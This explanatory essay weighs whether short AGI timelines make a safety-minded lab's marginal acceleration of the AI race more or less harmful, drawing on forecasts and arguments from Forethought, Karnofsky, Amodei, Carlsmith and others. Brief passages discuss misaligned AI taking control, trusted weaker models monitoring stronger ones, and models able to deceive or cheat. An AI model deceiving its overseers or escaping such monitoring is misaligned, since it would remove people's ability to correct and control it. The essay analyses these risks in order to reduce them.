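# How short AGI timelines change the cost of marginally accelerating the AI race

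## What it means to speed up the AI race at the margin

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI systems of their day. They are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The AI race is their competition for customers, engineers, chips and investment along the way. Many researchers worry about the race because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, a problem called alignment. Takeover risk is the probability that misaligned systems permanently take control from humans, which might happen if a lab builds AGI before someone solves alignment.

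Marginal acceleration is the small amount by which one lab, team or hire brings AGI forward, compared with a world in which they stayed out. Some people who take the risks of AGI seriously build frontier systems anyway. They reason that AGI is coming whether or not they take part, and that the lab in the lead at the critical time should be one that takes more precautions than its rivals. The standing objection is that a careful lab competing at the frontier also makes the frontier move faster. How much harm this does seems to depend on one's timeline, meaning how soon one expects AGI to arrive. But people who share a short timeline, of roughly one to five years, disagree about whether it makes the acceleration more or less harmful.

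Suppose a researcher has a job offer from a lab that takes more care than its rivals, though whether any existing lab does is an open question. Her work on training methods would make the lab's next model more capable. The lab also sells a coding assistant, and whenever it releases a new version, its rivals raise money, hire, and bring their own releases forward. She expects AGI in two years. If she expected it in twenty, should she feel better or worse about accepting?

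### Three factors

Her question has no answer until she separates the number of days by which AGI comes sooner because she joins, the takeover risk that each lost day adds, and the effect of her joining on who is in front when it counts. In symbols, the change in takeover risk is roughly

$$\Delta R \approx \Delta t \cdot r - \Delta p \cdot D$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the shift in days and $r$ is the added risk per lost day. $\Delta p$ is the rise in the probability that the careful lab leads at the critical time. $D$ is the reduction in takeover risk from having that lab lead instead of the developer that would otherwise lead. If $\Delta R$ is positive, joining does harm.

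Some invented numbers show how easily the net effect on risk can change sign. Suppose her joining shortens the timeline by two days, and each lost day adds 0.005 percentage points of risk, for a total of 0.01 points. Suppose it also raises the careful lab's chance of leading by one in a thousand, and takeover risk is 10 percentage points lower when that lab leads. That reduces risk by 0.01 points, so the two effects cancel. Someone who thinks each lost day adds twice as much risk should decline the job, and someone who thinks the careful lab's lead reduces risk by twice as much should accept it.

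$\Delta p$ can also be negative. If what rivals learn from the coding assistant helps them more than the revenue helps the lab, she would speed up the race while weakening her employer's position in it, and both terms would count against joining. The formula covers only takeover. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note that compares AI arriving early and late, separately assesses how good the future would be if humans stay in control, since a few people might still end up with most of the world's resources.

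### One-off gains and sustained speed-ups

The size of $\Delta t$ depends on how she speeds up progress. Suppose that in her first year she finds a training method worth a month of progress, and the lab publishes it, moving every lab forward by a month. The pass-through of this one-off gain is the fraction of that month by which AGI arrives earlier. Suppose also that a rival would have found the same method three years later. If AGI is two years away, it arrives a full month earlier, because the rival would not have found the method in time. If AGI is twenty years away, the rival's discovery would have closed the gap long before AGI arrived, so the pass-through is close to zero. If the lab had kept the method secret, the arrival date would probably have changed less, and the ranking of the leading labs more.

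Now suppose there is no single discovery, and her presence raises the yearly rate of progress at the frontier by a fixed fraction $g$ for as long as she stays. This is a sustained speed-up. If the remaining work would take $T$ years at the old rate, it now takes $T/(1+g)$, so AGI arrives earlier by

$$\Delta t = \frac{gT}{1+g} \approx gT$$

Let $g$ be 0.1 percent, which is surely generous for one person. If AGI is two years away, she brings it forward by about 0.7 days. If it is five years away, she brings it forward by 1.8 days, and if it is twenty years away, by 7.3 days, provided she stays for all twenty. If she leaves after three years, her total stops at about 1.1 days and becomes a one-off gain, which rivals can reduce like any other.

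So a short timeline shrinks what a sustained speed-up can do, while leaving rivals less time to cancel a one-off gain. The coding assistant can work in both ways. A version that merely shows rivals that some feature is possible hands them a one-off gain. If investors respond to its sales by doubling the rivals' budgets, the speed-up is sustained, and the further off AGI is, the more days it adds up to. (The arithmetic holds the rate of progress constant. Forecasters' models let AI systems contribute to AI research, which changes the sums.)

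### What a short timeline does to the other two factors

Preparation time is the time left for alignment research, security and policy before AI systems become able to cause a catastrophe. If it runs until AGI, one day is a 730th of the total when AGI is two years away and a 7,300th when it is twenty years away. If the value of preparation is spread evenly over the days, losing a day does ten times as much harm on the two-year timeline. But a sustained speed-up of 0.1 percent removes only a tenth as many days from that timeline, so the two effects cancel and it uses up 0.1 percent of the preparation time in either case. By contrast, a one-off gain of a month takes a twenty-fourth of a two-year timeline and at most a 240th of a twenty-year one.

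Probably nobody believes that every month before AGI is equally valuable, and much of the dispute is about how much a month is worth at different distances from AGI. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, there will be no major US government investment in AI safety and no binding international agreements on AI by then. It also expects a higher risk of AI takeover than on longer timelines, partly because the most workable defences use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, and these would work less well if capabilities jumped. But it also thinks that today's systems may be unusually safe because they pick up human values from the human writing they learn from, and that a short timeline makes it more likely that the critical systems will be of this type.

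Most of these considerations are about the level of takeover risk, but $r$ is the slope, or how much one more day would change that risk. Takeover risk might be very high on a short timeline and still barely change with an extra day, if a day is too little time for anyone to do anything useful. Forethought comes closest to addressing the slope when it judges that researchers and policymakers who can start work at once can probably reduce risk by more on short timelines than on medium ones. If that is right, time is very valuable to such people when little of it is left, though the note is about where to direct effort and does not estimate the value of a day.

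Forethought thinks that if automation comes by the end of 2027, one of the current US front-runners will very likely be the developer. By the end of 2035, there is a substantial possibility that China leads, or that newer American companies or a government project have overtaken today's leaders. By 2045, Forethought considers the US and China about equally likely to lead. The careful lab's present position therefore matters more if AGI is close. But the researcher then has less time to change that position, and the counterfactual leader is probably another American lab rather than an unknown developer. On a twenty-year timeline, $D$ might be much larger, but she could hardly claim to know how a hire made today affects $\Delta p$.

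Intuition is a poor guide to her question because the timeline changes the number of days lost, the value of each day, and the order of the leaders in the race. "AGI is close, so my speed hardly matters" holds for a sustained speed-up if the value of a day stays fixed, while "AGI is close, so every day is precious" holds if the number of lost days stays fixed.

### How far forecasts differ

How long she actually has is also disputed, with forecasts differing by decades. The shortest prominent forecasts come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who wrote in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team with no AI. That threshold concerns only AI research. Their term for something closer to AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating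 AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Participants estimated how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it does.

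Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has two questions that use still other tests. Its "weakly general" AI must do what a typical college graduate easily can. According to The Decoder, this includes the mathematics part of a university entrance test and a difficult video game, all within one system. The "first general AI system", according to a mirror of *When will the first general AI system be devised*, must be a single system that reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges deliberately ask difficult questions. It must also show general robotic ability, which the definition of AGI used here does not require.

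| Source | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, undated | Weakly general AI | None | Median September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) |
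| Metaculus, undated | First general AI system | None | Median November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, by agreement of most of the panel | That it happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 (middle half 2039 to 2065) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | The same (80% likely) | Median 2047 |

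Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the questions. An AI that can replace AI researchers might exist for some time before anything meets a test that covers every desk job and caps the price. The conditions matter too, and they pull the other way for the experts. Their 2050 applies only to worlds where AGI arrives this century. Multiply through by the 80 percent, and they give about a 20 percent chance by 2039, with even odds only in the later 2050s. (This is rough, since it combines medians from different answers.)

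The rest is real disagreement, and much of it depends on one report. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given that outcome a probability of less than 4 percent. Their extrapolations from the new estimate put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. They wrote quickly and say that the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would undermine the conclusions.

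The blogger Zvi accepts the report but doesn't go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The technology writer Naam rejects the picture in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI, he finds that the length of real research task the systems can handle is far below what the forecasts imply and, at OpenAI, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. He uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures, while the METR estimate is about Anthropic. The two sides are therefore partly describing different companies, and both could be right about the ones they describe.

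Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is some reason to discount the 2050 median. Another is that the survey behind it closed months before the METR report. The track record is weaker evidence about AGI itself, because no one has yet been able to score forecasts of its arrival.

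AI leaders have meanwhile shortened their timelines. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI in five to ten years. He now expects it in two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Inc. Russia reported that in late November 2026 his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent. Hassabis has admitted that he uses some of his urgent language to get governments' attention.

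These numbers are also unstable. The harder Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), had a median of June 2033 in late October 2025, more than two years later than the median in the table. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that most of the well-known forecasters it follows moved their dates later during 2025, but all those who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

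The researcher would therefore be unwise to put a single date into the formula. Suppose she gives even odds to two years and to twenty. Her sustained speed-up then brings AGI forward by four days on average, but nine tenths of that average comes from the twenty-year case. If losing a day does little harm in the twenty-year case and much more in the two-year case, multiplying the average shift by the average harm per day will overstate the expected harm. She has to calculate the harm separately for each timeline and weight each result by the probability she gives that timeline.

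## The view that short timelines make a careful lab's speed less costly

A recruiter at the careful lab could give the researcher four reasons not to worry about speed. Rivals are already going about as fast as they can, so one more competitor changes little. If AGI is two years away, a company that already leads the field will build it, so there is no point in waiting for a better one. Only a frontier lab can do some of the most useful safety work. And the lab has just two years left in which to add to the pace.

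People who work for Anthropic have made much of the public case for this view. Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI and is married to its president, so he has a large financial stake in the company. Joe Carlsmith wrote his account in November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic. Their jobs are a reason to check the arguments closely. But none of the three claims that speed is harmless, and Karnofsky and Amodei both say they want AI to progress more slowly.

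### Rivals would do it anyway

In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host asked Karnofsky whether other companies would slow down if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky thought progress would slow, mostly because some people who now work on capabilities would stop. But even if everyone in the world who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expected only "a slight slowing down". He thought the remaining companies would take the investment and a lot of the talent, and would be delighted to have fewer competitors.

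Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to slow down and speeds up only for fear that the others will. People in that position should ask what would happen if everybody who reasons as they do made the same choice. Karnofsky thinks this reasoning mostly doesn't apply to AI because too many of those racing either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, so their choices aren't correlated with his. Carlsmith makes the same point in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* about developers who plan to race ahead whatever anyone else does.

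Anthropic officially holds this view. Business Today (2026) reports that the company argues in its constitution, which sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, that powerful AI is coming regardless, so safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi finds the same claim in a January 2026 essay by Amodei and complains that Amodei uses it to affirm his commitment to racing and to rule out trying much else.

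A short timeline helps the argument in one respect, because some of the ways a new competitor speeds up a field are slow. Investors see a newcomer succeed and fund more newcomers, students switch to the field, and chipmakers plan new factories. If AGI is two years away, much of this comes too late to matter.

However, "others would do it anyway" is a confident claim about a history that never happened. It is most believable about the lab's own research, since rivals are working on similar problems and would probably find similar answers. It is much less believable about the rivals' reactions to the lab, because without the lab they would have nothing to react to. A young company that catches up with the leaders proves to investors that catching up is possible, and its releases push the leaders to bring forward their own. Asking who would have hired its engineers misses all of this. (It would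 also be a mistake to count these reactions at face value. A chatbot that comes out three months early doesn't bring AGI forward by three months, since the research behind it was under way in any case.)

Closing a whole lab could delay AGI by weeks, even if other labs replaced most of its work. If the frontier consisted of five equal labs, one closed, and the other four replaced four fifths of its contribution, progress would continue at 96 percent of its former rate. AGI that had been two years away would then arrive about 30 days later. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that progress is proportional to effort. The researcher's own share of the 30 days would be tiny, but the argument is meant to excuse the lab as well as the researcher.

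There may be fewer than five frontier labs. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a September 2026 commentary, Alberto thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that the others will find it hard to catch up. With two equal labs and the same four fifths, closing one delays AGI by about 81 days, and the other would have less reason to hurry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, which makes it an unlikely example of a lab whose absence would make little difference.

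Karpf also denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He thinks technologies develop towards whatever makes money, and regulation can change what makes money. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that someone else may build it anyway. But he adds that a clear solution in principle is to stop everyone until they know how to build it safely. So whether others would go ahead depends partly on politics, which a leading lab has some influence over.

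Later events give some reason to doubt Karnofsky's view of his rivals. In 2025 he said he would be astonished if Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, secretly wished that AI would slow down. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for a slower pace, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that both Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. Alberto adds Google DeepMind's Hassabis to the list. This is weak evidence, because it is easy to endorse a slowdown. Musk also said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Still, these companies' leaders seem more open to slowing together than Karnofsky expected, and if they are, the prisoner's dilemma describes their situation better than he allowed.

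### No better leader has time to appear

On a long timeline, bringing AGI forward leaves less time for a better developer to emerge, such as a more careful company or an international project. On a short timeline, there is little chance of that happening anyway, so speeding up does little harm in this respect. If Forethought is right that a current American front-runner would build the critical systems, a month more or less would not change which developers might build them.

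One of two estimators in the appendix to Forethought's note gives the United States a 95 percent chance of beating China to AGI on the 2027 timeline and 80 percent on the 2035 one. The note adds that people who work on AI safety have unusual influence over the companies now in the lead, since many of them work at or with those companies. If they invent a new way to reduce risk or raise an unpopular concern, somebody in charge may listen. They would probably lose much of that influence if a government took over AI development or China took the lead.

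This makes a short timeline look better for anyone who trusts the people now in front. But the time before AGI could still be useful, because a law could make the same leaders behave differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and independent audits and would limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. If Congress needed three more months to pass it, the careful lab's extra speed could eliminate those months, even though no new company would have appeared in them.

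Forethought also expects that on the 2027 timeline AI will improve very quickly, mostly through better software, and that one company or government could gain enough of an advantage to dominate everyone else. If the United States has that advantage, the risk of a coup is about 22 percent on the 2027 timeline, 10 percent on the 2035 timeline and 7 percent on the 2045 timeline, according to one estimator. A lab that led in 2027, even one whose staff the researcher knows and likes, would therefore face a much greater temptation than a leader in 2035.

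Assuming that humans keep control, both estimators think the future would be worth more with automation in 2035 than in 2027, one by 29 percent and the other by 54 percent. They admit that repeating the exercise on another day could easily reverse the order. The two dates are also eight years apart, so the comparison is of little use for judging a difference of one month. But it doesn't support the view that an early AGI is good because familiar companies will build it.

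### Only a frontier lab can do some of the safety work

Karnofsky's case for a successful and careful lab rests mainly on what such a lab can do for safety. It can develop protective measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can become known as a responsible employer, so that rivals must become more responsible to win the same recruits. And it can report publicly how the most powerful models behave in tests and in ordinary use. He thinks a lab is much better placed to do these things if it has the most powerful or most popular models.

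Karnofsky's model for the cheap measures comes from farm animal welfare. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. The pledges cost little and refusing them brought bad publicity, so companies agreed quickly. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that companies have kept perhaps half or more of the pledges. He is comfortable with a strategy that makes the situation better without making it good. The analogy is limited because a careful lab competes in the industry it is trying to change, while the campaigners did not sell eggs.

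Amodei calls his version of this the Race to the Top. When recruits say that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A more visible example came in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like an employee's who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same.

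That example supports the defenders, particularly on a short timeline, where a norm that takes ten years to spread is useless. It also shows that labs can deliver less than they promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wrote in December that the labs had let evaluators in but had not given them the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. He thinks the labs are still doing something good. But while the easier part of the norm spread within days, neither company has adopted the harder part, full access.

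A better argument is that being close to the frontier helps a lab study alignment. Amodei writes that the models of 2023 could not deceive or cheat to any significant degree, so using them to study alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models. If AGI is close, what they learn is also more likely to apply to the systems that will be dangerous. A lab without such models needs someone else's permission to examine them. Embedded evaluators weaken this argument a little, since outsiders can get access this way without building a model, provided at least one company is willing to let them in.

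The argument about warnings is harder to assess. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei said the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that revealed serious dangers to cybersecurity. Only a company with such a model could have given that warning, but Anthropic had to build it first, and rivals learned what was possible at the same time as everyone else. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's views on misalignment carry unusual weight because it leads the industry. Karpf describes the company as preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market, which suggests a reason to discount those views.

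Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. Zvi takes this as an admission that a lab could set an example from second place, or from a tie for first. He also argues that Anthropic's strategy draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practice and one towards superintelligence, and that the best practice on offer is nowhere near good enough to justify the race to superintelligence. If he is right, the case for doing safety work at the frontier supports keeping up with the leader but gives a lab much less reason to overtake it.

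Carlsmith judges Anthropic to be net positive in expectation because its likely benefits seem to him greater than the harm from its marginal contribution to racing, shorter timelines and risky development. A frontier company, he writes, can do good alignment research on its own models and publish the results, show the public when models behave alarmingly, and push for sensible regulation or a pause. At the right moment it could also switch to using AI for large amounts of alignment research. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do such things, and he feels worse about the present AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic.

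He gives no estimate of either side, and he raises several objections himself. He notes that without Anthropic, its staff would be doing something else, and some of them might be more useful spread across governments, non-profits and other companies. He distrusts any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling commercial cost. He thinks there may come a time when it should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks no company has an adequate plan for preventing that. He still calls the company net positive because he is comparing it with a world in which others build the technology, but he says he is less sure of this conclusion than he would like to be.

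None of this reasoning involves how soon AGI will arrive. A short timeline strengthens it only if the careful lab's good actions are quick enough to matter and the harm from its speed shrinks. Publishing an alarming result can take only weeks, but changing an industry's habits or the law may take more than two years.

The researcher also cannot justify taking the job just by pointing to Carlsmith's decision to join. He does not think the company's overall effect settles whether someone should work there. He writes that a new employee usually strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, but that a particular job can push in a better direction. He joined to help decide what character Claude should have. Her job would be to make the next model more capable, which is close to the usual case, so her justification depends more than his on the lab's overall effect being good.

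### Fewer years in which to add speed

A sustained speed-up takes fewer days off a short timeline than off a long one. If the lab in the five-lab example opened five years ago and has had the same effect on the pace ever since, it has already brought AGI forward by about 76 days, and closing it now would not recover those days. If AGI is two years away, closing the lab would save only the 30 days it would otherwise take off the remaining time, compared with 304 days if AGI were twenty years away. Someone could therefore regret that the lab was founded and still think, on a short timeline, that it should carry on.

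The argument's weak point is its assumption that a lab's effect on the pace of AI progress has stayed the same. A young lab with a few dozen researchers barely speeds up progress, while a leading lab may speed it up a lot. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and a lab with the best such systems presumably adds more to the pace than it used to. If AGI is only two years away, and the lab sped up progress by 1 percent in its first five years and speeds it up by 10 percent now, it has brought AGI 18 days closer so far and will bring it another 73 days closer, so most of the harm is still avoidable.

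The argument also leaves out the value of each lost day, which two of the careful lab's defenders believe has risen as AGI has come closer. Karnofsky thinks that if everyone who worried about AI had stayed out of the field ten years ago, the slowdown would have been larger than it would be today, but each month of it would have been less valuable because people wouldn't have done much with the time. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 for the same reason, and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If the value of a day has risen faster than the number of lost days has fallen, the same lab's speed does more harm on a short timeline than on a long one, and its defenders would need its safety work to make up the difference.

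## The view that short timelines make every month of speed more costly

On this view, losing a month does more harm when timelines are short, because alignment research, new laws and better security all have to fit into the time left before AGI. A month is less than 1 percent of a ten-year timeline but more than 5 percent of an eighteen-month one.

Some of the best-known people with short timelines make this argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario that the US vice president read. Kokotajlo thinks delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems it brings, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Larsen wants its development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

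The fraction alone proves little, since a month is equally long on any timeline. It matters if preparation has diminishing returns, because people do the most useful things first and each further month adds less. Suppose every doubling of the time left is worth the same amount. Shortening eighteen months to seventeen then costs about seven times as much as shortening 120 months to 119. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* values time roughly this way, guessing that each doubling of the period between understanding how to reach AGI and strong superintelligence is worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the future. (A sustained speed-up takes the same share from every timeline, so on this assumption it does equal harm on all of them. The friend's argument applies to the loss of a given month.)

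### Work that takes calendar time

The friend next argues that money and people cannot always make up for a lost month. Suppose a new safety team needs a year to hire, train and set up before it produces anything useful. If AGI is eighteen months away, the team has six working months, and losing one cuts its output by a sixth. If AGI is ten years away, the team has nine working years, and losing a month cuts its output by less than 1 percent. But if the team needed two years to set up, it would produce nothing on the short timeline, with or without the extra month.

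Forethought sees this problem in AI safety funding. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, it expects donors to struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully, because there is so little time to start projects or train researchers. Some political work takes even longer, since helping a candidate win a junior office may help only once that person reaches a more powerful one. Security probably has similar delays, because a lab can buy equipment quickly but needs time to vet its staff and test its defences.

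Experiments take time too. Phil Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers are trying to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process. Similarly, more chips let an AI lab run more experiments at once, but some calculations within each experiment must wait for others to finish. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results before they know what to try next.

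Trammell expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. He thinks this could produce a large but limited one-time jump in how many can work together usefully. He is writing about technological progress in general, so the limits he describes also apply to the research that leads to AGI and may lengthen the timeline. But if someone else's work brings the date forward, safety researchers will still face steps that they cannot shorten by adding staff.

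How long those steps take is uncertain. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord compared deep research to a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. He was less certain of this than of his other reasons for starting work early, and he noted that examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most. Even a two-year sequence, which fits easily into a ten-year timeline, would be too long for an eighteen-month one.

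Speeding up AGI by a month also takes a month from every alignment researcher. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in 2022 that delaying AGI by a year would give the whole alignment field another year, including its best researchers, who might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. They concluded that 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers should work on buying time. They assumed that alignment is hard and that AGI was five to fifteen years away.

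The same reasoning gives an estimate of how much safety work the researcher's job would offset. Suppose a thousand people work on safety and she speeds up AI progress by 0.1 percent. On a two-year timeline, each of the thousand loses about 0.7 days, which adds up to roughly two years of one person's work. She would therefore cancel out the work of one average safety researcher for as long as she stayed. This result is the same on any timeline, but a short timeline makes the lost time harder to replace.

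### When AI systems do the safety work

In an essay on slowing AI development, written on his own behalf while he worked at Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that calendar time will still matter even if AI systems can soon do decades of alignment research in a few months. He reasons that developers build AI in stages, and that at each stage they need enough time to make sure the next one won't destroy humanity. He thinks handing alignment research to AI systems helps a great deal, because human researchers are scarce and slow. But if the next stage arrives before those systems have finished, their work comes too late, however fast they did it.

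Automating alignment research may even make losing a month more harmful. If AI systems could do useful alignment research at thirty times the human pace (an invented figure), losing a month of their work would be like losing two and a half years of human work. This holds only if people can trust the results and the systems have enough computing power. A lab that used all its chips to make the next model more capable would get no safety research done, however fast its AI systems could work.

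Carlsmith also considers the harms of delay. While people wait for safe superintelligence, they go on dying of diseases it might cure, and civilisation stays exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. He estimates that a further year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts the whole future or only people alive now. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades, because the easiest research would come first. The friend's argument depends on this pattern of diminishing returns. If the first years of preparation do the most good, people with only eighteen months to prepare cannot spare many of them.

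However, his essay is mainly about coordinated slowdowns lasting years. He worries that an international slowdown could concentrate power in a few hands or give up ground to authoritarian countries. These worries hardly apply to one researcher who declines one job. The benefits are also smaller, since her refusal delays AI progress by only a day or so while everyone else carries on.

### "Others will do it anyway"

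The 2023 post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* treats the argument that rivals would soon have done the same work as a dangerous excuse. It starts from the premise that anyone who gives unaligned AGI more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe should regard faster public progress towards it as obviously bad. There may be exceptions, but they need overwhelming evidence, and a plausible story about what competitors would have done is not enough.

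The post gives several reasons for doubting such stories. Few people worked at the cutting edge of AI, and before ChatGPT they faced little commercial pressure, so ideas that look obvious in retrospect could have gone unnoticed for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. A small group around the text-adventure game AI Dungeon supposedly knew about it for a few years before the labs adopted it. A commenter replied that labs had often discussed the idea, that it became popular once models were good enough to use it, and that any delay had almost no effect on timelines.

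Whoever is right about that episode, the argument has weakened since. If ideas go unnoticed because few people are looking, that should happen less often now that several rich companies are looking. But a short timeline strengthens the argument. If AGI is eighteen months away and rivals would need two years to find a method, they would find it too late for the recruiter's excuse to hold.

Another claim in the post is that small steps taken early have large effects later, because progress compounds. Commenters objected that this doesn't follow from the exponential growth it assumes. If capability grows at a rate $k$ and a discovery multiplies it by $m$, every later milestone arrives earlier by

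$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln m}{k}$$

whether the discovery comes early or late. Compounding would matter if the discovery also attracted investment that raised $k$. But then a short timeline would leave less time for the effect to build up, so this part of the post is a better argument against speed on long timelines. (Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose views the post criticises, answered that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later.)

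Its warning that small accelerations add up is harder to dismiss. The total could be large if everyone who worries about AI excuses their own contribution because it is small. A hundred people like the researcher, each adding 0.1 percent to the pace, would together take about seven weeks off an eighteen-month timeline, though each person's share would be only about half a day.

The post also recommends distrusting arguments for capabilities work, because money and prestige reward people who believe them and because any one group can go ahead without the others' agreement. A commenter who had worked on two alignment teams said that colleagues mostly felt pressure in the other direction, from their peers and from their own worry that they might be adding to the danger. So the warning may be unfair to safety researchers whose work happens to improve a model. It applies better to someone who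 has been offered a job improving models at a frontier lab.

Carlsmith adds that believing a race is inevitable can help bring it about. He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. One of them estimates that the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If it expects its rival to rush, it has reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if the others cooperate too. A country that calls the race inevitable therefore gives its rival more reason to rush. Carlsmith acknowledges that the example doesn't apply to competitors who think the risk is imaginary.

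### High leverage and the price of time

Forethought's estimates of leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct, also seem to support this view. Forethought thinks efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work having the most at the short end and funding at the long end.

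Forethought values a future without takeover 30 to 50 percent more highly if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point on the later timeline would therefore have more leverage on the earlier one only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced people who can start at once could do this.

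Suppose they do, and that 2027 is two years away and 2035 ten years away, as they were when Forethought wrote. On the short timeline, they then remove 1.5 points of risk in 24 months, or about 0.06 points a month. On the long timeline, they remove 1 point in 120 months, or about 0.008 points a month. The average month on the short timeline therefore removes more than seven times as much risk. Even after allowing for the greater value of avoiding takeover on the long timeline, that month does at least five times as much good, so losing it should do correspondingly more harm.

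This inference depends on where the leverage comes from. Part of it comes from neglect, because governments and donors will have had little time to recognize the problem, and part from the higher risk, which leaves more risk to reduce. A well-placed adviser might also do most of her good in a single meeting, by persuading a company not to release a dangerous model. If that meeting would happen just before AGI regardless of when AGI arrives, having AGI arrive a month sooner reduces her impact very little. High leverage makes losing a month harmful only to the extent that people achieve their results through work that takes time.

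Extra time may be valuable on short timelines even though extra money has little leverage. If donors have billions they cannot spend because projects take too long to start, a few more months would let them use some of it, and may be worth more to them than another donation.

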